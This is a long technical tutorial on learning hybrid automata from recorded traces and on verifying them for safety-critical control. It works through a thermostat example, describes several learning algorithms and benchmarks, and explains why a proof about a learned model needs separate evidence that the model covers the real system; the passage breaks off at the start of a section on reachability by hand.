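# Verifying hybrid-system models learned from data before they are used in safety-critical control

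## What a hybrid system is and what a proof about a learned model says

A hybrid system combines quantities that change smoothly with instantaneous switches between modes. In a house with a thermostat, the temperature changes gradually, while the heater is either on or off. Cruise controllers, insulin pumps and electronic car brakes are also hybrid systems. *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations* (2025) lists robotics, autonomous driving, power systems and biology among the fields where such systems occur.

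Many of these machines can injure people, so their designers want more than a record of successful tests. One option is formal verification, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes as rigorously determining whether a system satisfies a specification. Designers prove that a mathematical model of the machine never enters a dangerous state. Traditionally they wrote the model by hand from the laws of physics, but an algorithm can also fit it to recordings of the machine at work. The proof is then about the fitted model, and showing that the result also holds for the machine requires separate methods and assumptions.

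### The hybrid automaton

The usual formal description of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton. The definitions by Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, and by Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, differ in notation but share these parts:

- a finite set of modes, the discrete operating states of the system (heater on, heater off);
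- a continuous state x, which is a list of real numbers such as a temperature, or a position and a velocity;
- a set of initial states, each of them a mode together with a value of x;
- for every mode, a flow, meaning the equation that governs x while the system is in that mode;
- for every possible switch from one mode to another, a guard, meaning the condition on x under which the switch may happen;
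- for every switch, a reset, which gives the value of x just after the switch. Often x simply stays as it was.

The *Survey of modeling, analysis and control of hybrid systems* allows the flow to be a differential equation in continuous time or a difference equation in discrete time. The survey also notes that rewriting a physical model as a hybrid automaton can be difficult, especially for the guards and resets.

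A bouncing ball shows why hybrid models use resets. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, models its height x and velocity v with a single flow, free fall under gravity. The guard is x = 0, where the ball touches the ground. On contact, v jumps to −cv, where c is a damping coefficient between 0 and 1, and x stays the same. An instantaneous reset is more convenient than modeling the ball's continuous deformation during impact, which is very fast compared with the flight.

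A hybrid automaton can allow more than one behaviour from the same starting state. In Henzinger's thermostat, the heater may turn on once the temperature falls below 19 degrees and must turn on by the time it reaches 18. This freedom, called nondeterminism, lets a model represent a machine whose exact behaviour is unknown.

### A heater read once a minute

A smaller thermostat, in discrete time, is enough to make the rest concrete. Let x(k) be the room temperature in °C at minute k. At each reading the thermostat first sets the mode: off if x(k) is at least 21, on if x(k) is at most 19, and otherwise the same as before. Then the temperature moves to its next value:

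x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + 3 if the heater is on,

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + 1 if the heater is off.

The heater has two modes, each with its own flow. The guard is x ≥ 21 for switching off and x ≤ 19 for switching on. No switch resets the temperature. The two flows share the factor 0.9, the rate at which the room loses heat, and differ only in the constant. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes this kind of overlap in heaters, which lets data from one mode help identify the other.

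Temperatures below 17 or above 23 degrees are unsafe. The room approaches 30 degrees if the heater stays on and 10 degrees if it stays off, so safety depends on when the system switches between these modes. Here is a run that starts at 20 degrees with the heater off.

| Minute | Temperature (°C) | What the thermostat does | Mode until the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | nothing, x is between 19 and 21 | off |
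| 1 | 19.00 | switches on | on |
| 2 | 20.10 | nothing | on |
| 3 | 21.09 | switches off | off |
| 4 | 19.98 | nothing | off |
| 5 | 18.98 | switches on | on |

From here the pattern nearly repeats every four minutes.

### Traces, reachable sets and safety

A trace is a recorded time series of the inputs and outputs of one run. The temperature column above is the output part of a trace, and this heater has no outside input. The mode column would usually be missing from a real log, because a room sensor measures temperature and not the state of a relay. Roehm and colleagues distinguish the state trace, which is internal, from the output trace, which an observer can record.

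One trace describes only one run. The run above never goes over 21.09 degrees, but a run that starts at 20.9 with the heater on reaches 21.81 a minute later. Verification has to cover all runs, so it uses the reachable set Reach(M, k), the set of all states that the model M can be in at step k, over all allowed starts, inputs and disturbances. Suppose the heater is off at the start and the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. After one minute the room is between 18.55 and 19.45. The guard splits this interval at 19. In runs at or below 19, the heater turns on and the temperature is between 19.695 and 20.1 at minute 2. In runs above 19, the heater stays off and the temperature is between 18.1 and 18.505 at minute 2. So Reach(M, 2) consists of two separate pieces.

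An over-approximation is a computed set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and may be larger. The interval from 18.1 to 20.1 degrees is an over-approximation for minute 2, and it includes 19 degrees, which the model cannot have then. Tools use over-approximations because exact reachable sets are computable only in special cases, and no algorithm decides safety for hybrid automata in general. The extra states make the result less precise but do not invalidate a proof.

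A safety property specifies a set B of unsafe states, and M is safe if Reach(M, k) and B share no states for any k. For the heater, B contains every temperature below 17 or above 23. For a car, B can change from step to step, for example when it is the region that other traffic might occupy. If an over-approximation of Reach(M, k) shares no states with B at any step, M is safe, because the over-approximation contains every reachable state. If the over-approximation overlaps B, the result is inconclusive, because M may be unsafe or the overlap may contain only states that M cannot reach.

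Reachable sets, computed step by step, cover a limited stretch of time. An invariant can cover all of it. It is a set I of states that the system never leaves once inside, so that x(k) in I implies x(k+1) in I. If I contains every initial state and no unsafe one, the model is safe forever. (Henzinger also attaches an "invariant condition" to each mode, which only limits how long the system may remain in that mode. The two notions are easy to confuse.)

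### Why anyone learns such a model

One could guess the equations for the heater, but not for most machines. Samari and colleagues observe that accurate models are often unavailable, and that existing ones are typically either incomplete because they are simplified or too complex to be useful.

Car brakes show why engineers learn models from data. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) studied a brake on a test bench. The friction between pad and disk depends on material, temperature, wear-in and surface contamination in ways that are hard to model analytically. In one experiment they treated the hydraulic unit as a closed box, as a manufacturer must when a supplier keeps its algorithms secret, and fitted a small neural network to its input and output pressures. A new supplier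 part or a software update can also invalidate a model, and taking fresh measurements is quicker than deriving the physics again.

Samari and colleagues distinguish indirect methods, which first fit a model to the data, from direct methods, which go from data to a guarantee without building a model. They say the weakness of indirect methods is that the mismatch between the fitted model and the true system remains difficult to quantify.

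### The argument in two premises

When a designer concludes from a verified model that a machine is safe, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The model never reaches an unsafe state.
2. The model covers every behaviour of the real system.
3. Therefore the real system never reaches an unsafe state.

Roehm and colleagues formalize this. Let S be the real system, M the model and ψ the safety property. They ask for a conformance relation S ≼ M such that if S ≼ M and M has ψ, then S has ψ. In terms of sets, if Reach(S, k) lies inside Reach(M, k), and Reach(M, k) contains no unsafe state, then Reach(S, k) contains none either. The inference is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt at least one of the premises.

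Reachability analysis, invariants and barrier certificates (functions whose level sets separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones) address premise 1. They can settle it conclusively because the model is a mathematical object; for the heater model, an invariant proves the premise. To support premise 2, engineers add uncertainty to the model until it contains the recorded traces, derive bounds on the learning error from assumptions about the system, calculate the probability that a new run will also fall within the model, and monitor the machine in operation for departures from it. Learning produces the model but does not by itself establish either premise.

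Premise 2 is a claim about the physical world, so computation alone cannot prove it. Roehm and colleagues say that one cannot prove a physical model against reality, so their test looks for a counterexample, a measurement that lies outside the model's reachable set. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adds that models of physics necessarily deviate from reality, and that only measurements during operation can show whether the model represents the environment faithfully.

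Platzer uses a joke to show that a proof about a model may not apply to a real system. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, can prove that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it fell. Renaming the input file from bouncing-ball to car and rerunning the proof also succeeds, but it makes no car safer. Platzer distinguishes whether the model was built right, which the prover can check, from whether it is the right model. It is not the right model even for real balls, because the proof takes c = 1, meaning that the ball loses no speed on impact, and every real ball loses some. A real ball does not bounce higher than it started, but the proof with c = 1 does not establish this, because the real ball's motion is not among the model's motions. A model that allowed every c from 0 to 1 would include far more balls, and the height limit would still hold.

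Widening a model can also make its safety proof fail. Suppose the heater model also allows an unexplained disturbance of up to 2 degrees in either direction each minute. It now covers draughty rooms, crowded rooms and many other conditions. But from 20.9 degrees with the heater on, the modelled temperature can reach 23.81, and the safety proof no longer holds. Widening the model makes it more likely to cover the real system but harder to prove safe. Roehm and colleagues describe the best model as one with just enough nondeterminism to cover the system, which leaves the most room for verification.

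### Why a small average error is not enough

Most methods for fitting a model minimise its average prediction error over the recorded data. A low average error supports neither premise, though it is easily mistaken for evidence of safety.

Suppose a badly designed heater's on mode adds 5 where the good one's adds 3, so it takes the room from 20.5 to 23.45 degrees in one minute. A learning algorithm might reproduce this heater with zero error, and the model would be unsafe because the heater is.

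The problem with premise 2 is that a small average error allows occasional large ones. Suppose the original heater model is exact in 999 minutes out of 1,000, and in the remaining minute somebody opens a door and the room loses 3 degrees more than predicted. The mean absolute error is 0.003 degrees, far less than a household thermometer can show. But if the door opens at minute 4 of the run in the table, the next reading is 15.98 and the room is in the unsafe region. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) make the general point in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that models of this type describe the system well on average but do not bound its deviation from the model, so a property proved for the model holds for the system only if the designer has accounted for all deviations.

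Errors can also grow over a long prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of an agent's actions, notes that each output becomes the next input, so a local error alters everything after it. Switching can make this growth abrupt. In the table, the room is at exactly 19.00 degrees at minute 1 and the heater goes on. If the real room had been at 19.01, the heater would have stayed off, and a minute later the room would have been at 18.11 instead of the predicted 20.10, so an error of 0.01 degrees would have grown to about two degrees.

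The survey adds that an average can hide errors concentrated in particular regions of the state space, and that a good fit to past data is not direct evidence that a model will be accurate under changed conditions. For example, a heater log from one mild autumn may contain no data recorded with a frozen window. The survey also cites work in which accurate one-step predictions did not necessarily mean good control.

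### Why the check comes before deployment

Even if only measurements can test premise 2, cost is one reason designers do not simply run the machine and watch. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues point out that a mismatch between model and machine can hide unsafe behaviour until integration or acceptance testing, when correcting a defect costs orders of magnitude more because the repair involves changes to requirements, architecture and control logic. If the model predicts a set of behaviours wide enough to include the real ones, designers can find any overlap with the unsafe region during design.

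An alarm must also come in time. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a monitor whose alarm is correct but comes too late for the backup plan to recover the system. A monitor is useful only if a safe action is still available when the alarm comes, and that has to be worked out beforehand, on a model.

### Learned plant, learned controller

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, and whatever chooses its inputs the controller. In the heater example, the plant is the room with its heating element, which accounts for the flows 0.9x + 3 and 0.9x + 1, and the controller is the thermostat rule with its thresholds 19 and 21. The hybrid automaton contains both. Either can be learned from data, and which one is learned matters a great deal.

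The neural network that Lützow and colleagues fitted to the brake's hydraulic unit is a learned plant model. It approximates a separate physical device, so it has a learning error, and premise 2 is that someone has bounded that error.

Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, did the opposite. Their algorithm learned a controller, in the form of a hybrid automaton, from recordings of people following other cars. They modeled the surrounding traffic by hand, as a leading vehicle that can do anything within set limits on speed and acceleration. The proof is about the learned controller that would drive the car, so it still holds if the controller imitates human drivers badly, though passengers may dislike the ride. Premise 2 requires that the handwritten vehicle model cover the behavior of real cars, and that the software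 in the car do what the verified automaton does.

Neural networks used as controllers follow the same pattern. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a line of work in which the safety specification refers to the states of a plant model. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), this model is typically a set of differential equations or a hybrid automaton. The result of analyzing the network depends on the plant model, however thorough the analysis is.

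A more worrying case is a controller optimised inside a learned plant model. *Towards Safe World Models* explains that optimisation searches over many candidate actions and prefers those with the best predicted outcomes, and some of those predictions are good only because the model is wrong. The controller may then steer the machine towards situations where the model's predictions are too favourable. Verifying the controller against the same model would not reveal this, since the proof would use the same wrong predictions.

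## Learning a hybrid automaton from recorded traces

The heater example began with known equations, but in practice an engineer often has only a log of readings without mode labels. An algorithm must work out how many modes there are, which flow each one follows, and which guards and resets connect them. Control engineers call this task identification, and computer scientists call it synthesis or model learning.

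*FaMoS* (Plambeck, Bracht and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method: cut the traces into segments, group the segments into modes, fit a flow to each mode, and learn when the system switches. Systems with resets need one more step. A mistake in one step carries over into later steps. Earlier methods were broadly the same, including HyBUTLA (2012), POSEHAD (2022) and HAutLearn, the software behind *A Framework for Identification and Validation of Affine Hybrid Automata* (Yang, Beg and colleagues, 2021).

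### Why modes and flows have to be found together

The log has no mode column, and the flows are unknown. Fitting each mode's flow by ordinary regression requires knowing which minutes belong to that mode, but labeling each minute with the flow that better predicts the next reading requires knowing the flows.

The heater run in the previous section has five steps between readings. A single straight line fitted to all five predicts about 19.8 degrees whatever the present temperature, and is off by up to 1.3 degrees. When the on steps and off steps are separated, the lines 0.9x + 3 and 0.9x + 1 fit almost perfectly. But five steps and two modes allow 2⁵ = 32 ways of labelling the steps, and a day of readings allows 2¹⁴⁴⁰. *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations* formulates the task as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some unknowns (here the mode labels) must be 0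 or 1, and notes that the search space grows exponentially with the number of samples.

Plambeck and colleagues point out that learners of finite automata can converge to the exact system, but learners of hybrid automata have no such guarantee. García Soto, Henzinger and colleagues (2019), in *Membership-Based Synthesis of Linear Hybrid Automata*, cite a result that learning even deterministic timed automata, whose continuous variables all run at the same rate, may require exponentially long data. Practical methods therefore look for abrupt changes in the motion and assume those are the switches.

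### Cutting the traces

Gurung, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Learning nonlinear hybrid automata from input–output time-series data*, estimate the slope of the trace at every sample twice, once from the samples before it and once from the samples after it. With two earlier samples, the first estimate is (3x(n) − 4x(n−1) + x(n−2)) / 2h, where h is the time between samples. In their experiments they used five samples instead of two. The two estimates, u and v, agree in the middle of a segment but differ near a switch. A sample becomes a candidate change point if the relative difference ‖u − v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖) exceeds a threshold. One switch usually produces several neighbouring candidates, so a second test picks the one closest to the switch.

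The algorithm misses switches when the threshold is too high and detects false ones when it is too low. Gurung and colleagues set the threshold to 0.01 for a pair of tanks and to 0.99 for an engine whose only output is its speed. With a single output, the relative difference between two slopes is 1 whenever they have opposite signs, so a threshold of 0.99 cuts the engine trace only where the speed switches between rising and falling or where one slope is at least about 200 times the other. The learned modes therefore depend on the threshold as well as on the engine.

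The method also needs a high enough sampling rate. With five samples on each side, it needs at least nine samples between switches. The heater stays on for about two minutes at a time, so a log with one reading a minute would supply only about two samples, which is too few, while a reading every ten seconds would supply about twelve.

FaMoS finds change points without fitting slopes. It compares the ten samples before each moment with the ten after it, shifts both windows to start at zero, and adds up the absolute differences. It marks peaks in that sum as change points. It also runs this test on the signal's derivatives, because some switches alter only the acceleration. Derivatives amplify noise, and Plambeck and colleagues say that FaMoS is not yet well adapted to noisy or sparsely sampled real data. HAutLearn looks for peaks in the second difference of the trace, and HyBUTLA uses wavelet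 analysis with thresholds that the user sets by hand.

A missed change point leaves two flows in one segment. Yang and colleagues argue that this does limited damage in HAutLearn, because the equations that fit such a segment rarely fit any other, so the segment ends up in a very small group that is easy to spot.

### Grouping the segments into modes

One way to compare segments is by shape. Dynamic time warping stretches two sequences in time to match them as closely as possible, then adds up the distances between matched points. Gurung and colleagues put two segments in the same mode if this distance is below one threshold and a measure of how evenly the two sequences advance is above another. Because the distance depends on the signal's units and length, they had to set its threshold separately for each system, from 1.0 for an oscillator to 560 for the engine.

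Segments that follow the same flow can have different shapes. With the heater on, a room at 10 degrees warms by 2 degrees in the next minute and a room at 26 degrees by only 0.4, although both follow 0.9x + 3, where x is the current temperature. Shape comparison may split such segments into different modes. Plambeck and colleagues had this problem with a heating system with a variable power input, where shape comparison alone misassigned 64 segments.

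HAutLearn compares equations instead. For each segment, it considers the set of all linear models whose average error on that segment is at most a tolerance σ. It assigns two segments to the same mode if their sets overlap, meaning that one model fits both within the tolerance. It merges different flows if σ is too large and splits one flow into several if σ is too small. The overlap test is also slow, and the number of tests grows with the square of the number of segments. In the comparison by Plambeck and colleagues, HAutLearn took 384 seconds to group the segments of a simple heating system and exceeded the 30-minute limit on three of the five systems. FaMoS can group segments by shape first and then run the overlap test only on the resulting groups. This took 16 seconds on the simple heating system and eliminated the 64 errors on the variable heating system.

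Both comparisons work poorly when two modes share a flow. Gurung and colleagues assume this never happens. Their oscillator benchmark has four modes but only two flows, and their algorithm returned two modes. Merging modes that share a flow can be harmless, but Yang and colleagues tested an object that crosses a grid of cells, several of which have the same flow but different exits. HAutLearn therefore merges two modes only if their flows and guards match and the same guard never leads to different places.

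### Fitting the flows

Gurung and colleagues use a polynomial template whose highest degree the user sets. They find its coefficients by linear regression on the estimated slopes, leaving out samples close to a change point. FaMoS fits a difference equation, y(k+1) = A·y(k) + B·u(k), where y holds the present and some past outputs and u holds the inputs. With either method, a template too simple for the physics leaves an error that more data will not remove.

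Noise is a problem when samples are close together, because it may be larger than the change in state over one step. Yang and colleagues fit the change over j steps instead of one, assuming the input stays constant over those steps. With j = 10, they recovered accurate models of two systems from traces with uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05.

These fits minimise or limit an average error, which has the weakness that the previous section described: rare large errors can hide in it.

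### Guards and resets

To find a guard, Gurung and colleagues collect the last sample of every segment that ends in a given switch, and the sample just before it. The switch happened at the last sample but not at the one before, so the guard's boundary should lie between them. They fit the boundary with a support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap.

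The heater log shows how wide that gap can be. The heater stayed off at 19.98 degrees and switched on at 19.00, and it stayed on at 20.10 and switched off at 21.09. Boundaries midway between these readings would lie at 19.49 and about 20.60, while the true thresholds are 19 and 21. Faster sampling would narrow the gap. (A later section shows what a misplaced guard does to a proof.)

For a bouncing ball, Gurung and colleagues recovered the exact reset, which changes the velocity v to −0.8v. The learned guard was a formula in height x, velocity and gravity that did not resemble the true condition x ≤ 0. At an impact velocity of −20.55, typical of the data, it reduced to x ≤ 0.020, which is close to the true condition. The formula is reliable only near the impact speeds in the traces.

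Their resets come from linear regression between the last state before a switch and the first state after it. A user who knows some physics can improve these resets with annotations, such as that a temperature never jumps or that a gear number is always from a fixed list. On the tanks, these annotations reduced the learned model's average error from 0.9 to 0.2 for one output and from 1.3 to 0.3 for the other.

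Verifying the learned automaton is a problem because its modes have no invariant condition, the rule that limits how long the system may stay in a mode. A simulator that switches as soon as a guard holds will reproduce the bounce. But in the automaton as Gurung and colleagues define it, a guard permits a switch without forcing one, so a tool that explores all runs would also find runs in which the ball falls through the floor.

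HAutLearn uses RANSAC to fit planes to the states at the change points. It draws random candidate planes, counts how many points lie within a tolerance of each, and keeps the plane with the most. It treats points near no plane as outliers and discards switches for which it finds no valid plane. It finds no guard if the required number of nearby points is too high, and spurious guards if the number is too low.

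FaMoS learns a decision tree that predicts the mode at the next sample through yes-or-no tests on the current mode and variable values. For the simple heating system, the tree tests only which mode is active and whether the temperature has passed that mode's threshold, which is 24.75 in one mode and 20.2 in the other. The tree is easy to read, but FaMoS does not model resets.

The last step is to join the pieces into one automaton. Gurung and colleagues turn each group into a mode and define at most one switch for each ordered pair of modes. HyBUTLA and HAutLearn start from a prefix tree, in which every trace is a branch listing its modes in order, and merge similar branches. Each merge lets the model combine the start of one trace with the end of another, a sequence the real machine may not be able to produce.

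### Editing an automaton until it captures every trace

García Soto, Henzinger and Schilling (2021), in *Synthesis of Hybrid Automata with Affine Dynamics from Time-Series Data*, start from an explicit requirement on the result. First, they approximate each recorded series by a trajectory f made of pieces, each of which solves a linear-plus-constant differential equation and stays within a tolerance δ of every sample. The algorithm extends each piece for as long as one equation can meet the tolerance, so it cuts the trace and fits the flows in a single operation. Then they build an automaton H that ε-captures every f. By definition, H ε-captures f if H has a run σ such that

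max over t of ‖f(t) − σ(t)‖ ≤ ε,

where the norm is the largest difference in any coordinate.

The algorithm processes the traces one at a time and checks whether the current automaton already captures each one. It takes the set of states where a run could start, moves the set forward under a mode's flow, and at each sampled time removes the states outside a tube of radius ε around the trace f. If no states remain, no run through that sequence of modes captures the trace. If some remain, an optimiser checks whether runs from the corners of the set stay in the tube throughout. For linear flows, checking the corners is enough. The tube is convex at every instant, so when runs from all the corners stay inside, runs from the states between them do too. If every corner fails, the algorithm shrinks the set slightly and tries again.

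If the automaton does not capture the trace, the algorithm edits it, minimising first the number of new modes, then new switches, then changes to guards and invariant conditions. García Soto and colleagues give an example with one mode in which x grows, another in which it decays, and a switch only from growth to decay. A new trajectory decays and then grows beyond the growth mode's current limit. The algorithm's preferred repair adds a switch from decay to growth and widens that limit, with no new mode. Edits only add behaviour, so the automaton still captures all earlier traces.

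The algorithm checks only runs that switch at the same moments as f. It can therefore miss a run that switches slightly earlier or later, and add unnecessary structure to the automaton. The 2019 version by García Soto and colleagues let the run switch anywhere between the neighbouring corners of the trajectory, but its flows had constant slopes.

For a heater that turns on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, ten simulated runs with precision ε = 0.1 were enough to recover the two modes and both switches. After 100 runs, the learned guards were 17.9 ≤ x ≤ 19.1 for switching on and 20.9 ≤ x ≤ 22.1 for switching off, which are the original guards with a margin of 0.1. Lowering ε made the model much larger, because the flow varied slightly between simulations and a single mode could no longer represent all the variants. The learned model had 3 modes at ε = 0.07, 5 at 0.04 and 13 at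 0.01.

Searching for the minimal edit can be slow. On three heart recordings, a tolerance of δ = 0.05 gave 8 modes in 157 seconds. Reducing it to δ = 0.02 gave 7 modes but took 3,115 seconds, because the trajectories then had up to 13 pieces instead of 7.

### What capturing the traces says about new runs

By the triangle inequality, every training sample lies within δ + ε of some run of the model. This bounds the error of the worst sample, which an average error does not. Recorded data can still lie slightly outside the model. If δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a proof that the modelled room stays below 23 degrees only shows that the recorded temperatures stay below 23.15. To guarantee that they stay below 23, the model has to stay below 22.85. The bound δ does not apply between samples.

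A learned automaton that captures every recorded run may still miss other runs of the system. García Soto and colleagues (2019) sampled runs from an automaton in which one switch could happen anywhere from 0 to 5. The learned guard for that switch ranged from −0.09 to 1.83 after ten runs and from −0.09 to 4.32 after 100. The learned automaton captured every training run at both stages, but even the later guard would exclude a real switch at 4.9.

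Capture also does not imply that the model's other runs are realistic, since an automaton that permits every behaviour captures any data. To exclude such an automaton, the 2019 method guarantees that every corner of every guard and invariant condition lies within ε of a recorded point. This restricts the model's behaviours enough that a safety proof may succeed, but it ties the model to the places the recordings visited. That makes premise 2 of the safety argument, that the model covers every behaviour of the real system, less likely to hold.

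The same paper proves that the algorithm is complete, meaning that for any automaton in a broad class, some set of trajectories makes the algorithm return exactly that automaton. The theorem does not give engineers a way to tell whether their data are such a set.

### Benchmarks for the nonlinear method and for FaMoS

Gurung and colleagues trained on 64 simulated traces for each of five systems and tested on 32 others. The table gives the average time-warping distance between the true and predicted traces of the first output, with annotations.

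| System | Samples per trace | Distance, Gurung and colleagues | Distance, POSEHAD | Learning time, Gurung and colleagues | Learning time, POSEHAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 13,000 | 1.8 | 9,566 | 337 s | 41,536 s |
| Two tanks | 9,300 | 0.2 | 8,100 | 383 s (without annotations) | 13,772 s |
| Switched oscillator | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 25 s | 404 s |
| Excitable cells | 50,000 | 58.1 | 3.1 billion | 2,359 s | 191,050 s |
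| Engine | 1,000 | 42,000 | 13 trillion | 48 s | 198 s |

The gap is enormous, but some of it may come from the set-up. Gurung and colleagues switched off POSEHAD's usual scaling of the data and chose its parameters by a simple manual search. The distance is a sum over all matched points, so the ball's 1.8 is tiny, and the engine's 42,000 is roughly 20 to 40 units of engine speed per matched pair. The measure also stretches time to make the traces match, so a model that switches late can still score well. A good score is therefore weak evidence of safety if the unsafe region depends on time. Averaging also obscures bad runs, such as the ball's worst test trace, which scored 16.4.

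For the engine, the algorithm produced automata with up to 37 modes and 137 transitions. They followed the engine's speed much better than POSEHAD did, but there is no reason to think the engine has 37 distinct operating states, and a verification tool has to handle every mode and transition. In the tanks benchmark, the learned automaton instead lacks the mode with both valves open, because no training trace visited it.

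More training data did not always help HAutLearn. On the oscillator, it was as accurate as the new method with five training traces, but with 64 it learned a guard that let the model switch too early from the second switch onwards. It also took 1,442 seconds with 64 traces, against 25.

Plambeck and colleagues measured delay and deviation separately. They trained on up to eight simulated traces per system and tested on one, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On an irrigation system with three tanks and eight modes, FaMoS predicted switches to within 0.11 seconds and values to within 0.013, compared with 2.98 seconds and 0.187 for HAutLearn. The two tools' errors were much closer on the simpler systems. Separate figures for delay and deviation are more useful for a safety argument than a warped distance, but these come from a single simulated test trace per system.

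### Two newer approaches

*Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations* (September 2025) relaxes the mixed-integer program to make it tractable, letting each sample belong partly to several modes with shares that add up to 1. The algorithm alternates between two convex problems, finding the best shares for fixed flows and then the best flows for fixed shares. Afterwards it assigns each sample to the mode with the largest share, and a classifier draws the boundaries between the modes.

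The paper proves that the error after rounding is at most the error before rounding plus the sum, over all modes, of each mode's share times the distance between its prediction and the chosen mode's. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees, the on flow predicts 21, the off flow predicts 19, and a noisy sensor then reads 20.9. Shares of 0.95 for on and 0.05 for off match the reading exactly, so the bound for rounding to on is 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which equals the actual error. The method needs measurements of the full state and its derivative, and it does not learn resets. The alternation makes the problem manageable, but the joint problem is still not convex, so a poor starting guess may lead to a poor answer.

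*CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no mode labels. A reset makes a trace jump, and neural networks are bad at learning jumps, so CHyLL treats the states just before and just after a reset as the same point. This glues the state space together along the guard and makes the motion continuous. One neural network maps the state into a higher-dimensional space, where the glued shape fits without crossing itself. A second network learns one continuous flow there, and a third maps the result back. Training uses only the time series, and the algorithm treats unusually large jumps between neighbouring samples as resets.

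On 200 test traces of a bouncing ball, CHyLL had a mean squared error of 0.271, against 0.332 for a neural differential equation without gluing. On a point moving across a square whose opposite edges are joined, CHyLL's error was 0.0165 and the neural differential equation's was 0.083. A version with explicit neural guards and resets failed to train on any of the four systems. The advantage was less clear in a ball-juggling control task, where a controller using CHyLL had an average cost of 5.2 and one using a Koopman model, which represents the motion as linear in a learned space, had 4.4. Teng and colleagues leave random disturbances and partly hidden states to future work.

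CHyLL's drawback for verification is that it contains no guards, resets or separate flows that an engineer could inspect or enter into a tool for hybrid automata. A proof would have to deal with the neural networks themselves.

### Error bounds for switched systems

Under certain assumptions, statistical bounds indicate how well a model will do on untested data, which the accuracy figures above do not. Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, derive bounds that hold for every model in a class at once. This matters for hybrid systems because the learning algorithms are mostly heuristics, and nobody can say in advance which model they will return.

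Suppose a model has p parameters of B bits each, so that the class contains at most 2^(Bp) models. Let L̂ be the average loss on n recorded samples, L the expected loss on new data from the same process, and M the largest possible loss. Successive samples of one trace depend on each other, so the proof divides them into 2μ blocks of a samples each and uses every other block. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

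L ≤ L̂ + M·√( 2((Bp + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/α′)) / μ ), where α′ = α − 2(μ − 1)β(a) must be positive.

The coefficient β(a) measures how much dependence remains between samples a steps apart. Long blocks make it small but leave fewer blocks to count.

A second bound replaces blocks with single samples that are *a* steps apart, and its margin shrinks as the model fits better. Metakalard and colleagues compared the two bounds on a linear system with one parameter and 200,000 samples. The average squared error was about 0.98, mostly from noise. The first bound added a margin of 3.3, and the second added 0.63.

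The theorem requires that the process be stationary (its statistics do not change over time), that its outputs be bounded, and that its dependence on its past fade over time. A heater that repeats exactly the same cycle forever would not meet the last condition.

For switched systems, the bound covers the flows but not the guards, because the loss is the squared error of whichever mode fits best, min over j of (y − f_j(x))². If the room is at 20 degrees and the next reading is 19, the off flow predicts it perfectly and the loss is zero, even if the learned guard would have had the heater on. The bound also limits only the average error.

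### Passive and active learning

All the experiments above are passive, meaning the algorithm learns from whatever traces it receives. An active learner chooses its own experiments. The template for this approach is Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns a finite automaton by querying whether the system accepts particular sequences and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is incorrect, the answer includes a counterexample.

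The log shows only that the heater's switch-on threshold lies between 19.00 and 19.98 degrees, but queries can narrow this range. An experimenter who can set the room temperature could start at 19.49 with the heater off, see whether it comes on, and then repeat the test at the midpoint of the remaining interval. Seven experiments would narrow the interval to less than 0.01 degrees. A passive learner has to wait until readings happen to fall close to the threshold.

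In 2019, García Soto and colleagues proposed finding the parts of a learned automaton that the data support least and querying the system about them, but left this as future work. Their algorithm accepts new traces as they arrive, so it could easily use the results of these queries, but it does not choose which traces to collect. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that divides the state space into cells and uses automatic testing to generate enough data for the learner.

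Querying a physical system has limits that querying a finite automaton does not. Tests cannot confirm that a proposed model is correct, because at best they fail to find a counterexample. Some of the most important experiments are also unsafe, since an engineer cannot push a patient's blood sugar dangerously low to find out where a guard lies.

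## Computing the reachable set of a learned model

Premise 1 of the safety argument is that the learned hybrid automaton never reaches an unsafe state. The most direct way to establish this is to compute an over-approximation of the automaton's reachable set. The computation is the same for a learned automaton as for a handwritten one.

### The algorithm

Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019), in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, describe the standard algorithm as a search through pairs, each made up of a mode and a set of continuous states. The algorithm keeps a queue of pairs to explore, which at first holds only the initial mode with the initial states. For each pair in the queue it takes these steps:

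1. Propagate the set through the mode's flow, which gives every state the system can reach while it stays in that mode. This collection of states over time is the flowpipe. States that violate the mode's invariant condition drop out.
2. Intersect the flowpipe with the guard of every switch that leaves the mode.
3. Apply the switch's reset to each intersection that is not empty. The result is a set of starting states in the successor mode.
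4. If many sets pass through the same guard, merge them into one larger set.
5. Add each new pair to the queue, unless a set already explored for the same mode contains it.

The algorithm stops when the queue is empty or when it reaches a limit on time or on the number of switches. An empty queue means the search has reached a fixed point, so exploring further adds nothing. If no time limit cut off a flowpipe, the explored sets then contain every state the model can reach, and their union is an invariant (the next section describes how to search for invariants directly). If the algorithm stopped at a limit, the result covers only runs up to that limit.

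### The heater by hand

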